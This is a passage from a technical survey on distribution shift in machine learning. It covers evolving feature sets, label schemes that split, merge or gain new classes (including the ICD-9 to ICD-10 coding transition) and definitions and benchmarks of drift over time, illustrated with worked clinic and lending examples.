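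Hou and colleagues built a method on this idea, using the example of sensors in a nature reserve. The batteries have a known lifespan, so the staff can install new sensors shortly before the old ones fail. There are then three periods: a long one with only old features, a short overlap with both, and a long one with only new features. The method works as follows:

1. In the first period, train a model on the old features.
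2. In the overlap, find the matrix M that best reconstructs the old features from the new ones, by minimising Σ ‖x_old − Mᵀx_new‖².
3. In the last period, reconstruct the old features for every new case and give them to the old model, which continues to learn from them. At the same time, train a second model directly on the new features.
4. Average the two predictions, and after each case reduce the weight of the model with the larger loss.

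At the start of the last period, the old model has the advantage of its long training. Later the new model usually catches up, because it uses real measurements and not reconstructions. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the total loss of the average over T cases exceeds that of the better model by at most

√[ (T/2) ln 2 ]

This is about 0.06 per case over 100 cases and about 0.02 per case over 1,000. Hou and colleagues also describe a version that selects one of the models at each step, with a guarantee relative to switching once from the old model to the new one at the best time.

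They tested the method on 30 datasets. In nine of them, they created the new features artificially by multiplying the originals by a random matrix. Twenty came from Reuters news articles in pairs of languages, with one language as the old features and the other as the new. The last contained real radio signals from antennas that tracked moving goods. The table gives the accuracy in the last period for four of the datasets:

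| Dataset | New model only | Old model, fixed | Old model, still learning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit (artificial) | 76.7% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Svmguide3 (artificial) | 68.0% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Reuters, English to French | 90.2% | 76.9% | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| Reuters, Italian to French | 86.3% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 86.4% |

The old model helped on the small artificial datasets, where the new model had only a few hundred cases to learn from. On the larger Reuters datasets, the new model did nearly as well without it, so the overlap mattered mainly at the start.

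The reconstruction was probably far from perfect. The least-squares problem has a unique solution only if the overlap contains at least as many cases as new features. For English to French, it contained 50 cases for 24,892 new features, so the data left most of M undetermined. The method also assumes that the true label arrives right after each prediction. A lender that waits years to learn who defaults could still estimate M, but could not update the models or their weights in time.

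*Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (2019) later relaxed the assumption that all the old features disappear together. It allows features to vanish at different, unpredictable times, so there may be no period in which both the old and new feature sets are complete. *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2020) keeps the three periods but adapts the method to limited storage.

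### Columns with no replacement

Sometimes a column disappears without any overlap or equivalent. The simplest response is to fill the gap with the column's average in the training data, or with its most common value if it is categorical. Cheng and colleagues tested how well models cope with missing columns on twelve datasets, removing more and more columns at random. On two-class tasks, the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell by 6.5% when a fifth of the columns were missing, 19% when two fifths were missing and 31% when four fifths were missing. The accuracy of TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, fell by 2.2%, 4.2% and 6.6%. Each loss is measured from the model's own starting accuracy, so a model with a smaller loss is not necessarily more accurate.

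The loss grew roughly in line with how strongly the missing columns correlated with the label. These correlations can therefore give a developer some idea in advance of which columns' absence would most harm a model's performance. But the experiment left the other columns unchanged. When a hospital changes its record system, those columns may change too, as staff record some measurements more often or in different units.

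Cheng and colleagues did not test added columns, because a model can ignore them and generally performs as well as before. But if a new column contains the result of a better blood test, the model will not benefit from it until someone collects enough labelled cases to retrain it.

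## Labels whose set or meaning changes over time

Labels, like inputs, can change over time. A clinic that sorts its patients into "flu" and "no flu" may later need a label for a new illness, or separate labels for two types of flu. It may also keep the label "flu" but change what counts as flu. In each case, the old and new values of P(y) and P(y|x) are not directly comparable.

### Five kinds of change

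Let y_old be the label a case would get under the old scheme, and y_new the label it would get under the new one.

| Change | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Class c appears** | c is a new label, and its cases had no label before | A new illness reaches the town |
| **Class c disappears** | c is an old label, and its cases have no label now | The clinic stops treating colds and drops the label |
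| **Class c splits** | y_old = c exactly when y_new is one of c₁, …, c_m | "Flu" becomes "flu A" and "flu B" |
| **Classes c₁, …, c_m merge** | y_new = c exactly when y_old is one of c₁, …, c_m | "Flu A" and "flu B" become "flu" |
| **Class c changes its definition** | c is in both schemes, but some cases have y_old = c and y_new ≠ c, or the reverse | "Flu" now requires a positive laboratory test |

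If an illness dies out but its label stays available, the change is ordinary label shift, with a weight of zero for the illness. Many schemes have a catch-all class such as "other", and adding a new class splits the catch-all if it already contained cases of the new class.

These are all changes in the scheme, but a single case can also move from one label to another while the scheme stays the same. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, illustrate both problems with software that infers gender from faces. They oppose such software but note that companies already sell it. If the only labels are "male" and "female", non-binary people have no correct label, and adding one would help. For a transgender person, a label recorded at one time may be wrong later, and an extra category doesn't fix that. They propose dating each label and estimating how likely it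 is to have changed since.

### Merging and splitting classes

A merge is a function g from old labels to new ones, so everyone who knows the old label also knows the new one. The probabilities simply add up:

P(y_new = c|x) = Σ P(y_old = b|x), summed over all b with g(b) = c

Suppose the clinic used to distinguish two types of flu, and 60% of feverish patients had type A and 20% had type B. After the clinic merges the two labels into "flu", the new label applies to 80% of feverish patients. The clinic can keep its old model and add the predicted probabilities for type A and type B.

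In a split, the function runs the other way, from new labels to old. Anyone with type A has flu, but a record that says "flu" does not reveal the type. The old records show that

P(A|fever) + P(B|fever) = 80%

and any division of the 80% fits them equally well. More old records would make the 80% more precise without saying anything about the division.

Old flu records are therefore only partly labelled. They rule out "no flu" but leave two possibilities open. In the clinic, this applies to 31% of the old records, and the other 69% keep a full label. A model can still learn from a partial label if its loss for such a record is

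−log [P(A|x) + P(B|x)]

If a patient is labelled only "flu", a model that gives a 50% chance of type A and a 30% chance of type B has the same loss as one that gives 10% and 70%, because both give flu a total of 80%. To train a model to distinguish the types, the clinic needs some patients whose type it knows.

Changing a label's definition is usually worse than splitting the label, because a patient recorded as having flu under the old definition might count as "no flu" under the new one. Unless the clinic can retest the samples, the old label is only evidence about the new one.

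### A new illness in the clinic

Suppose 20% of the clinic's patients now have a new illness, which causes a fever in 90% of them. Among the other 80%, the share with flu is still 31%, and the fever rates have not changed.

| | Flu | New illness | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fever** | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.048 | 0.420 |
| **No fever** | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| **Total** | 0.248 | 0.200 | 0.552 | 1.000 |

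The clinic doesn't know about the illness yet. It sees that "predict flu if fever" now flags 42% of patients, and applies the confusion-matrix estimator for label shift with its two old classes:

(0.42 − 0.087) / (0.774 − 0.087) = 48%

The true share is 24.8%, so the clinic overestimates flu by almost a factor of two. Flu has become less common among its patients. The estimator attributes all the extra fevers to flu because it has no other class in which fever is common.

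Correcting the model's predictions makes them worse. The old model gives a feverish patient an 80% chance of flu, and correcting for a prevalence of 48% raises this to 89%, but the true chance is 0.192 / 0.42 = 46%. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because two classes with fever rates of 8.7% and 77.4% can produce an overall rate of 42%. The EM algorithm would also estimate 48%, because that prevalence reproduces the fever rate exactly.

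If the clinic keeps using the label "no flu" for everyone without flu, including people with the new illness, its label set stays the same and the new illness causes concept shift, as the second illness did in the earlier example. The new illness is a new class only if the clinic wants to identify it separately.

### What open-set label shift assumes

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies the case where the frequencies of the k known classes can change and one new class can appear, but P(x|y) stays the same for every known class. Its motivating example is COVID-19. The developer has labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and wants to know how common each class is now and which class each new case belongs to.

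This is impossible without further assumptions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. Given any correct description of the new data, we can move some patients from the known classes into the new class and adjust the new class's input distribution to include them, without changing the distribution of all inputs. In the clinic, for example, we can halve the two known groups, to 12.4% with flu and 27.6% with neither illness. The new illness then accounts for 60% of patients and causes a fever in half of them, and the overall fever rate is still 42%. Flu could have any prevalence from zero to 54%.

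Garg and colleagues show that, when every class occurs in the new data, the frequencies can be recovered only if there are inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes are distinguishable from one another. The clinic fails this condition because people with the new illness come both with and without a fever. Meeting the condition does not guarantee recovery, but they also give two stronger conditions, either of which does.

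Under strong positivity, each known class produces some inputs that no other class produces. Suppose one flu patient in five has a symptom that nobody else has. If 4.96% of patients now have that symptom, flu prevalence must be 4.96% / 0.2 = 24.8%, whatever other symptoms the new illness causes.

Under separability, the new class shares no inputs with the known classes. Suppose everyone with the new illness has a rash and nobody else does. The clinic can then set aside the 20% of patients with a rash and apply the old estimator to the rest. The remaining patients have a fever rate of 30%, which gives a flu prevalence of 31% among them, or 24.8% of all patients.

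Small violations need not ruin the estimate. If only 90% of people with the new illness had the rash, and the rash was equally common among those with and without a fever, the same procedure would put flu at 27%. But the procedure works only if someone knows about the rash. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests a more general clue, the model's uncertainty, which should be high for inputs from a class it has never seen. That clue is missing here, because the clinic's model is 80% confident that any feverish patient has flu.

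When there are many inputs, Garg and colleagues use a method called PULSE. It first estimates how common the known classes are relative to one another and resamples the old data to match. It then trains a classifier to separate the resampled old data from the new data, and uses the classifier to estimate what share of the new data belongs to none of the known classes. Estimating each known class's share separately and assigning the remainder to the new class gives far too low a share for the new class, because the errors add up. On seven datasets of images, text and cells, which Garg and colleagues adapted to include a new class, PULSE improved accuracy by 10–25% over general methods for unseen classes.

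Liu and colleagues object that the conditions behind PULSE are hard to guarantee and fail even for normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. When the conditions fail, PULSE can give biased estimates. They assume instead that the density of each class, including the new one, is related to that of a reference class by

f_k(x) = f_0(x) exp(α_k + β_k·φ(x))

where the developer chooses the function φ, and α_k and β_k are unknown. Normal distributions with the same variance fit this form with φ(x) = x, however much they overlap. The assumption also yields confidence intervals for the class shares, which PULSE does not provide. But it is still an assumption about an illness that nobody has yet identified, and it can't help a clinic that records only fever, because any fever rate strictly between 0% and 100% fits the formula.

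### Relabelling old data or labelling new data

Once an organisation has adopted a new set of classes, it has to decide which cases to label with them. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) compared two strategies. One is to relabel the old images with the new classes. The other is to keep the old labels and use the new classes to label the same number of new images.

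Lin and colleagues used three image collections. In CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes split into 100. In iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, 123 biological orders split into 810 species. The third case was a real revision of Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes in which every pixel has a label. By their count, it had 66 classes in 2017 and 116 in 2021. The table gives average accuracy per class for the first two collections. For Mapillary, it gives the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their union, averaged over classes.

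| Training data in the second period | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images, relabelled | 65.3 | 71.3 | 29.1 |
| New images only | 65.8 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| New images, plus old images as partly labelled | 69.3 | 83.6 | 31.0 |
| The same, plus guesses at the old images' new labels | 70.4 | 84.3 | 31.4 |
| Old and new images, all with new labels | 71.3 | 84.5 | 31.7 |

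The first two rows differ little, since both use the same number of images with new labels. Labelling new images leaves the old ones available for training, and the third row adds them using the loss for partial labels described above. In the fourth row, a model also predicts the new label of each old image, and the old label is used to reject or correct predictions that contradict it. The result is close to that of the last row, with half the labelling.

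The partial labels were least useful on Mapillary, where using them did no better than training one network with separate outputs for the old and new classes (both scored 31.0). Lin and colleagues attribute this to merged classes. Mapillary's annotators had relabelled the images from scratch and put some objects from different old classes into one new class, so the old label no longer narrowed down the new one as expected.

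Two of the study's assumptions favour labelling new images. The first is that relabelling an old image and labelling a new one cost the same, although an annotator who can see the label "vehicle" might need less time to add the type. Lin and colleagues reply that most curators start from scratch anyway, to avoid carrying over old mistakes. The second is that the old and new images come from the same distribution. If the old images were ten years out of date, they would be less useful as extra data, but relabelling them would also be less worthwhile.

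### Learning new classes without the old data

Old data can't always be kept, for example because of privacy. Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, criticise the earlier study for storing everything, because a network that retrains on all its data has no chance to forget. In their version, the network learns the new classes in several steps, without access to data from earlier steps. Training on new classes then tends to overwrite what the network learned about the old ones.

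A common remedy is to penalise the new network when its outputs differ from its predecessor's. After a class is split into finer ones, this penalises correct answers. If the old network had only the label "vehicle" and the new one is learning "bicycle", they should label a bicycle differently. Muralidhara and colleagues' method, MoOn, adds the new network's probabilities for "vehicle" and "bicycle" and compares the sum with the old network's probability for "vehicle". Adding probabilities in this way also makes partial labels usable.

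They tested MoOn in seven settings, all of which involve labelling every pixel of an image. The table gives the average overlap score for three of them, after the last step:

| Setting | No protection against forgetting | Best earlier method | MoOn | All classes learned at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes), 7 steps | 8.7 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 55.6 |
| Mapillary, 2 steps | 8.7 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
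| Mapillary, 11 steps | 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 25.5 |

MoOn did much better than earlier methods on Cityscapes splits that Muralidhara and colleagues designed themselves. On Mapillary's real revision, it did no better than a method that assumes all new classes come from the unlabelled background, perhaps partly because 14 of Mapillary's new classes did come from there. The number of steps affected results far more than the choice of method, which suggests making one large revision rather than ten small ones where possible.

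MoOn also needs to know which old class each new class came from, and Muralidhara and colleagues leave merges to future work. Later research has relaxed a different assumption, that the data for old classes stays the same. Liu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *A Selective Learning Method for Temporal Graph Continual Learning*, consider networks of users, posts and products, where new topics keep appearing while posts on old topics change too. A stored sample of old posts would be out of date, so their method selects a small sample of current posts on the old topics, choosing ones that the previous model classifies well and that together resemble the full set.

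### Known changes to a labelling rule

In many organisations, a written rule produces the labels. A bank might mark a payment as suspicious if it is above 5,000 and goes abroad. If the bank lowers the limit to 3,000, some stored payments change from normal to suspicious, although nothing about them has changed. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this rule-induced concept shift. If Q_t is the old rule, Q_{t+1} the new one and z a stored record, the records that need a new label are those with

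Q_t(z) ≠ Q_{t+1}(z)

This is concept shift, but the bank knows exactly what changed and when, so it doesn't have to wait for the model's errors to rise. It can also correct the old labels without observing anything new.

The simplest way is to apply the new rule to every record and retrain the model. Lamaakal's method is designed to take less work. It compares the two rules to find the conditions that changed, then uses stored information about how each record got its label to find the records those conditions could affect. Suppose the bank has 10,000 payments, of which 800 are between 3,000 and 5,000, and 100 of those went abroad. Only the labels of these 100 can change, because the rule requires both conditions and so a domestic payment stays normal whatever the limit is. The method then relabels the affected records and updates the model with them, along with a sample of unaffected records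 to keep its other behaviour stable.

The benchmark, RuleShift-Bench, has four datasets: 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, 299,285 US census records, 2.5 million records of network traffic and 169,343 scientific papers linked by citations. Lamaakal wrote a labelling rule for each and revised it in seven ways. The revisions move a threshold, add a condition, remove one, exchange "and" for "or", change a relation between records, return to an earlier rule, or combine a new rule with a change in the data. The table gives averages over the first five:

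| Method | Accuracy | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Wait for a drift detector, then retrain | 87.6% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |

Using the known rule clearly beats waiting for a drift detector. The time saved is less certain, because the paper's times for the four datasets average 894 and 120 seconds, not 993 and 179. The method also found only 94.6% of the records whose labels had changed, so about one in 20 of these kept an outdated label. Lamaakal proves that the method should miss none if it correctly identifies the unaffected records, so the implementation must sometimes misidentify them.

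Relabelling everything takes 17 minutes of computing, which is not a serious obstacle for most organisations. Selecting which records to relabel matters more if applying the rule requires slow database searches or human judgement. Lamaakal's revisions are also all artificial, and real revisions are often harder to express as a change in a formula.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is probably the most important label set in medicine. Hospitals use its codes for billing and statistics, and developers use them as both model inputs and labels. The WHO completed the tenth revision in 1990. The United States adopted it for causes of death on 1 January 1999, but American hospitals and doctors kept using a version of the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, until 1 October 2015. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*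 (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the switch increased the number of codes from 14,567 to 71,486. That October, 99.8% of diagnoses already used the new codes.

Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, examined how the old codes used by specialists in internal medicine in Illinois map onto the new ones:

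| Mapping | Share of old codes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| One old code to one equivalent new code | 34% | None |
| One old code to several new codes | 26% | Split |
| Several old codes to one new code | 12% | Merge |
| Several old codes to several new codes, in a tangle | 25% | Splits and merges together |
| No new code | 2% | Disappearance |

Some splits need information that the old code didn't record. The new American pregnancy codes include the trimester, which the old ones generally lacked, so a program can't convert an old code without looking up the date. Other splits add a distinction without a clear meaning. The old code for "other and unspecified" hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) became two codes, "other" and "unspecified", and Caskey and colleagues say doctors have no intuitive way to choose between them. Four doctors in their study reviewed 295 common or tangled codes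 and found that 43% lost information, overlapped or changed their clinical meaning.

Estimates of how many codes have a single counterpart vary widely. Ellis and colleagues cite 5%, whereas *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* counts 10,741 codes with one counterpart and 5,297 with several. *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* notes that the official conversion files mark both exact and approximate matches as one-to-one, which probably explains much of the difference.

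Ellis and colleagues measured how the US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015 affected recorded disease rates, using insurance claims for an average of 22 million Americans a month from 2010 to 2017. They fitted a straight line to each category's monthly rate and allowed it to jump at the switch. None of the 19 broad ICD chapters jumped by 20% or more, but about one in six categories did in two systems that group the codes more finely. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92% at the switch, and diabetes without complications fell by 19%. The main reason was that the new codes explicitly link other conditions to diabetes. Under the old codes, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the patient would not necessarily count as having a complication.

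Such jumps do not always occur. The Canadian study *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* found that the move from the ninth revision to the tenth, of which Canada uses its own version, did not significantly affect estimates for most of the chronic diseases it examined, although the earlier move from the eighth to the ninth did.

### The same name with a different definition

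Among the categories that Ellis and colleagues discuss in detail, "acute myocardial infarction" (heart attack) had the largest jump. It rose by 131.5% in October 2015 in the system that the US government uses to adjust payments between health insurers. The rise occurred because the system had begun in 2015 to include a common type called non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction, which doctors distinguish by its pattern on an electrocardiogram, and not because the number of heart attacks had doubled. A second grouping system, which had always counted this type as a heart attack, showed no meaningful change.

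The heart attack category gained about 1.16 patients per 10,000 people, while "unstable angina and other acute ischaemic heart disease" lost about 0.90, which suggests that most of the added cases came from there. For a model that predicted the heart attack category, the label would have kept its name but changed its meaning. Someone who saw only the category totals might have mistaken the change for a real rise in heart attacks and applied a correction for label shift. That correction would have multiplied every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, even though the added cases were of a particular type.

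Death statistics have a similar problem but a better remedy. A death certificate can list several conditions, and coders follow rules to choose the underlying cause. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) explains that ICD–10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD–9 did. If a certificate lists pneumonia with another illness, coders are now more likely to choose the other illness. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *International Classification of Diseases* page puts the resulting fall in deaths attributed to pneumonia and influenza at about 30%, and the rise in deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease at 55% or more.

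To measure such effects, Anderson and colleagues coded a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both revisions. The comparability ratio is the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new revision divided by the number under the old one. Multiplying an old count by this ratio makes it comparable with new counts. Double coding, like running old and new sensors side by side, separates the effect of the new scheme from any real change in causes of death.

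The ratio, however, describes only the net effect. A ratio of 0.7 could mean that 30 of every 100 deaths left the category and none entered, or that 40 left and 10 entered. The national total is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a model that learns from individual records. Someone training such a model would need the double-coded certificates to see which deaths moved.

### Effects on predictive models

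In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained models on data up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease, then tested them on each later month. Performance declined slowly at first, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. Converting the old codes was not enough to prevent the rapid fall, since Lee and colleagues had already converted them all with the official files and kept only the first three characters, which removes most of the fine distinctions.

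They then reweighted the old patients so that each code was about as common as in the last three months of 2015, and trained the models to represent old and new patients similarly. Performance on patients from 2016 onwards improved only slightly. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.578 to 0.596 for one network and from 0.593 to 0.597 for another. Random guesses would score about 0.5 here. Reweighting can change how often a code occurs but not what it means. ICD codes also defined heart failure and stroke in this study, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new inputs from that of new labels.

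Defining labels by measurements instead of codes can reduce the problem. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* compared models for three conditions over time. The predicted risks became less well calibrated for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers had identified from discharge codes. They did not see the same shift for acute kidney injury, which they had identified from laboratory values with a fixed formula. The researchers suspect that changes in coding explain the difference, but they did not test this. Many conditions have no such formula, so researchers use codes.

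## Change as a sequence in time, and what temporal benchmarks show

Comparing 2013 with 2016 would show how much Lee, Yin and Zhang's heart failure and stroke models declined, but not how suddenly. The three standard kinds of shift have the same limitation, because each is defined as a difference between one training distribution and one deployment distribution. The definitions don't cover how fast the data changed, in what order, or whether the change was a trend or a cycle. They also treat the training data as coming from one distribution, although records collected over many years usually come from several.

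### Three histories with the same first and last winter

Suppose the clinic has records from four winters. Flu prevalence was 31% in the first and 62% in the fourth, and flu caused fever equally often throughout. The two winters in between could have looked like this:

| History | Winter 1 | Winter 2 | Winter 3 | Winter 4 | Winter 5, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady rise** | 31% | 41.3% | 51.7% | 62% | 72.3% |
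| **Single jump** | 31% | 31% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **Alternation** | 31% | 62% | 31% | 62% | 31% |

Winters 1 and 4 differ by the same label shift in all three histories, and the same formula corrects for it. But applying the formula to next winter requires a forecast of prevalence, and the three histories lead to different forecasts. A patient without a fever would have a 39% chance of flu after a steady rise, 29% after a jump and 10% under alternation. A doctor who prescribes an antiviral whenever the chance exceeds 25% should plan to treat all patients in the first two cases, but only those with a fever in the third.

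Pooling the four winters hides the difference between the histories. The average prevalence is 46.5% in every history, so a model trained on the pooled records would be the same for all of them. The clinic can tell the histories apart only if it knows the date of each record, and even then four winters are too few to be sure that a pattern will continue.

### Magnitude, path length and rate

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give every moment t its own joint distribution P_t(x, y). Drift occurs between t and u if P_t and P_u differ. For any distance D between distributions, they define:

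- magnitude: D(t, u), the distance between the start and the end
- path length: the sum of the distances over many small steps from t to u, in the limit as the steps shrink to zero
- average rate: path length / (u − t)

D can be half the sum of the absolute changes in the clinic's four-cell table. Under label shift with two classes, this equals the change in prevalence, so the magnitude is 0.31 in all three histories. The path length, measured from winter to winter, is 0.31 for the steady rise and the jump, and 0.93 for the alternation. The steady rise and the jump also have the same average rate, so only their yearly rates distinguish them. The largest yearly change is 0.10 for the steady rise and 0.31 for the jump.

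Path length is hard to estimate from samples, because sampling error adds to every step. If the clinic saw 1,000 patients a week and prevalence stayed at 31%, its estimates for consecutive weeks would still differ by about 1.65 percentage points on average. Over a year these differences would add up to a path length of about 0.86, when the true path length is zero. Longer steps reduce the error but miss any fluctuations within them.

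Webb and colleagues apply the same measures separately to P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y), which connects the usual kinds of shift with time. A bank could find, for example, that its customer mix changes slowly while the relation between inputs and fraud changes in sudden jumps.

### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring change

Most names for patterns of change assume that a stable period comes before and after the transition. Webb and colleagues define the main ones as follows, where the limits δ, μ and ν depend on the application:

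| Pattern | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | One stable distribution replaces another within a time δ |
| **Gradual** | During the transition, the distribution moves by at most μ in any period of length ν |
| **Incremental** | The distribution moves away from the old one and towards the new one, and never back |
| **Probabilistic** | Each case comes from the old or the new distribution, and the new one's share grows from 0 to 1 |
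| **Recurring** | An earlier distribution returns |
| **Cyclical** | Several distributions return in a fixed order |

These patterns can overlap. When flu prevalence rises steadily from one stable level to another, for example, the change is gradual, incremental and probabilistic. The names also vary between authors. Barboza and colleagues use "gradual" for a period in which the old and new distributions coexist, whereas Webb and colleagues call this "probabilistic".

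Incremental and probabilistic change need different remedies. Take the lender whose applicants default if their real income is below 100. If prices slowly double, then when they have risen by half, every applicant records 1.5 times their real income. An applicant who records 120 has a real income of 80 and will default. Suppose instead that prices stay the same, but the lender's branches switch one by one to a form in a new currency that doubles every figure. When half the applicants use the new form, the average recorded income is the same as in the first case, but an applicant who records 120 may have a real income of 120 or 60, and the chance of default is one in three. In the first case the lender should divide every recorded income by 1.5, and in the second it has to find out which form each applicant used.

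Inflation may also never stop, in which case there is no stable distribution at either end and most of these definitions don't apply. Magnitude and path length still apply.

Some changes are too short to be worth learning. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, a one-day online sale after Thanksgiving. A shop that retrains its model on that day's purchases may predict worse on Tuesday. Webb and colleagues regard only cycles with a fixed element, such as the length of the year, as inherently predictable. The slope of a steady trend is also constant and can be estimated, but the rise in the clinic could continue for only three more winters before prevalence had to level off below 100%.

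### Drift as dependence between data and time

Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, treat the time of an observation as a random variable T, so each record pairs data with a date. If nothing changes, the date provides no information about the data. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, drift occurs exactly when data and time are statistically dependent. Changes at moments when nobody could observe a case don't count as drift. In the information measure used earlier to compare two periods, drift means I(X,Y;T) > 0.

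This turns the search for drift into a test of independence, for which statisticians have many methods. Most drift detectors instead compare two windows of data, which can fail if the data change within each window. Suppose the average of a measurement follows a sine wave, and each window covers a whole number of cycles. Both windows then contain the same mixture of high and low values, so comparing them will not reveal a difference. A clinic that compares all of last year with all of this year can overlook the flu season for this reason. Hinder and colleagues keep a single window, attach a date to each case and test whether date and data are independent.

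They also prove that if there is drift, the average distribution before some date differs from the average distribution after it. Detectors that look for such a date can therefore find any drift in principle, but the date need not mark a sudden change. Both the steady rise and the alternation have such a date.

Dependence on time doesn't account for the order of events, however. Swapping the second and third winters turns the single jump into the alternation. The dependence is the same in both histories, 0.071 bits if every winter has equally many records, but the forecast should be 62% in one and 31% in the other. The definition would work just as well if T stood for a hospital instead of a year. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) also counts differences between places and between sensors as concept drift.

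### When successive cases depend on one another

The test of independence assumes that each record is a separate draw. Patients with an infectious disease violate this assumption, because one patient may have infected the next. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma. The clinic cannot observe the same winter twice. To learn the distribution in a particular week, it needs more patients from that week, but each adds less information if they infected one another. If it includes patients from other weeks, the distribution may have changed in between.

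Statisticians often describe an unchanging process as stationary, meaning that its probabilities are the same at every time. Hinder and colleagues show that a process can be stationary while the relation between inputs and labels keeps changing. In their example, the labelling rule is redrawn at random at regular intervals. Similarly, suppose a coin toss each autumn determined which of two flu strains reached a clinic, and P(flu|fever) was 80% with one strain and 40% with the other. Before the toss, the probability is 60% every year, so the process is stationary. But the clinic experiences only one sequence of winters, and a model trained in an 80% winter will overestimate the probability of flu in a 40% winter.

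Conversely, a wave with a partly random starting point can be non-stationary even though two measurements are almost always enough to work out the rest of its course. Hinder and colleagues therefore propose looking for unexpected change, meaning change that requires a model to be retrained. They call a history consistent with a class of models if one model from the class fits the whole history as well as separate models fitted to different stretches of it. The alternating winters are inconsistent with a constant prevalence but consistent with a model that predicts a bad winter every second year, so whether there is drift depends partly on what the model already allows for.

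### Wild-Time and a model trained on changing data

*Wild-Time* (2022) was an early benchmark of real changes over time. It compares 13 training approaches on five datasets, including portraits, news and health records. Some approaches are designed to learn features that stay valid, while others update the model step by step or combine several models. All did worse on later data than on data from the training period, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training on the pooled records. *Wild-Time* groups the approaches by technique rather than by kind of shift, so this result doesn't show which kind of shift caused the decline.

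Helli, Schnurr and colleagues had more success with small tables of data in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024). Their model takes a whole training set as input and predicts new cases without further training. They trained it on millions of artificial datasets, each generated by a network of causes and effects whose links changed over time. These changes produced covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and mixtures of them. On 18 test datasets, ten of them real, the model's accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competitors.

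Users did not have to identify the kind of shift before applying this model. The taxonomy helped describe the variety in its training data but played no part in choosing a method for a given dataset. The advantage may also depend on how closely the artificial changes resemble real ones.

### Which years to train on

Many tabular benchmarks can't be used to study change over time because their data have no dates. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 existing datasets that could contain changes over time, but only 15 of them came with dates. Its own datasets, from Kaggle competitions and a large technology company, all have dates, and the test data always come after the training data.

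Developers also need validation data to compare versions of a model and decide when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that choosing this data at random works better than taking it from the last part of the training period, as *TabReD* does, even though *TabReD*'s split imitates the later test. They kept the test data the same and changed only how they divided the earlier data. All eleven methods they tried improved, by an average of 2.17%.

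They traced this to two causes. The first is training lag, the gap between training and use that arises because the time-based split keeps the most recent data out of training. Removing this lag while keeping the same validation data improved three representative models by 1.62% on average. The second is validation bias. The validation data come from just after the training period and have changed less than the test data will have, so they favour models that do well only in the near future. Reducing this bias gained 0.59%.

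Cai and Ye then trained on the newest data and validated on the oldest, an order many developers would consider backwards. The average gain was 2.18%, about the same as with random validation, but results varied much less from run to run. The standard deviation was 17% higher than with *TabReD*'s split, whereas random validation raised it by 154%. They also recovered some lost information about cycles by giving models a periodic encoding of the date.

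The clinic's three histories show when training on recent data should help. In each, a model trained on winters 1 to 3 learns an average prevalence of 41.3%, and one trained on winters 2 to 4 learns 51.7%. The second figure is closer to next winter's prevalence after a steady rise or a jump, but further from it if bad winters alternate with mild ones. The kind of shift is the same in all three, so a developer could not have used the taxonomy to predict which training period would work better. A random validation set is also unsuitable for estimating future performance because it mixes the years together, like the test that hid the effect of the hospital's new record system.

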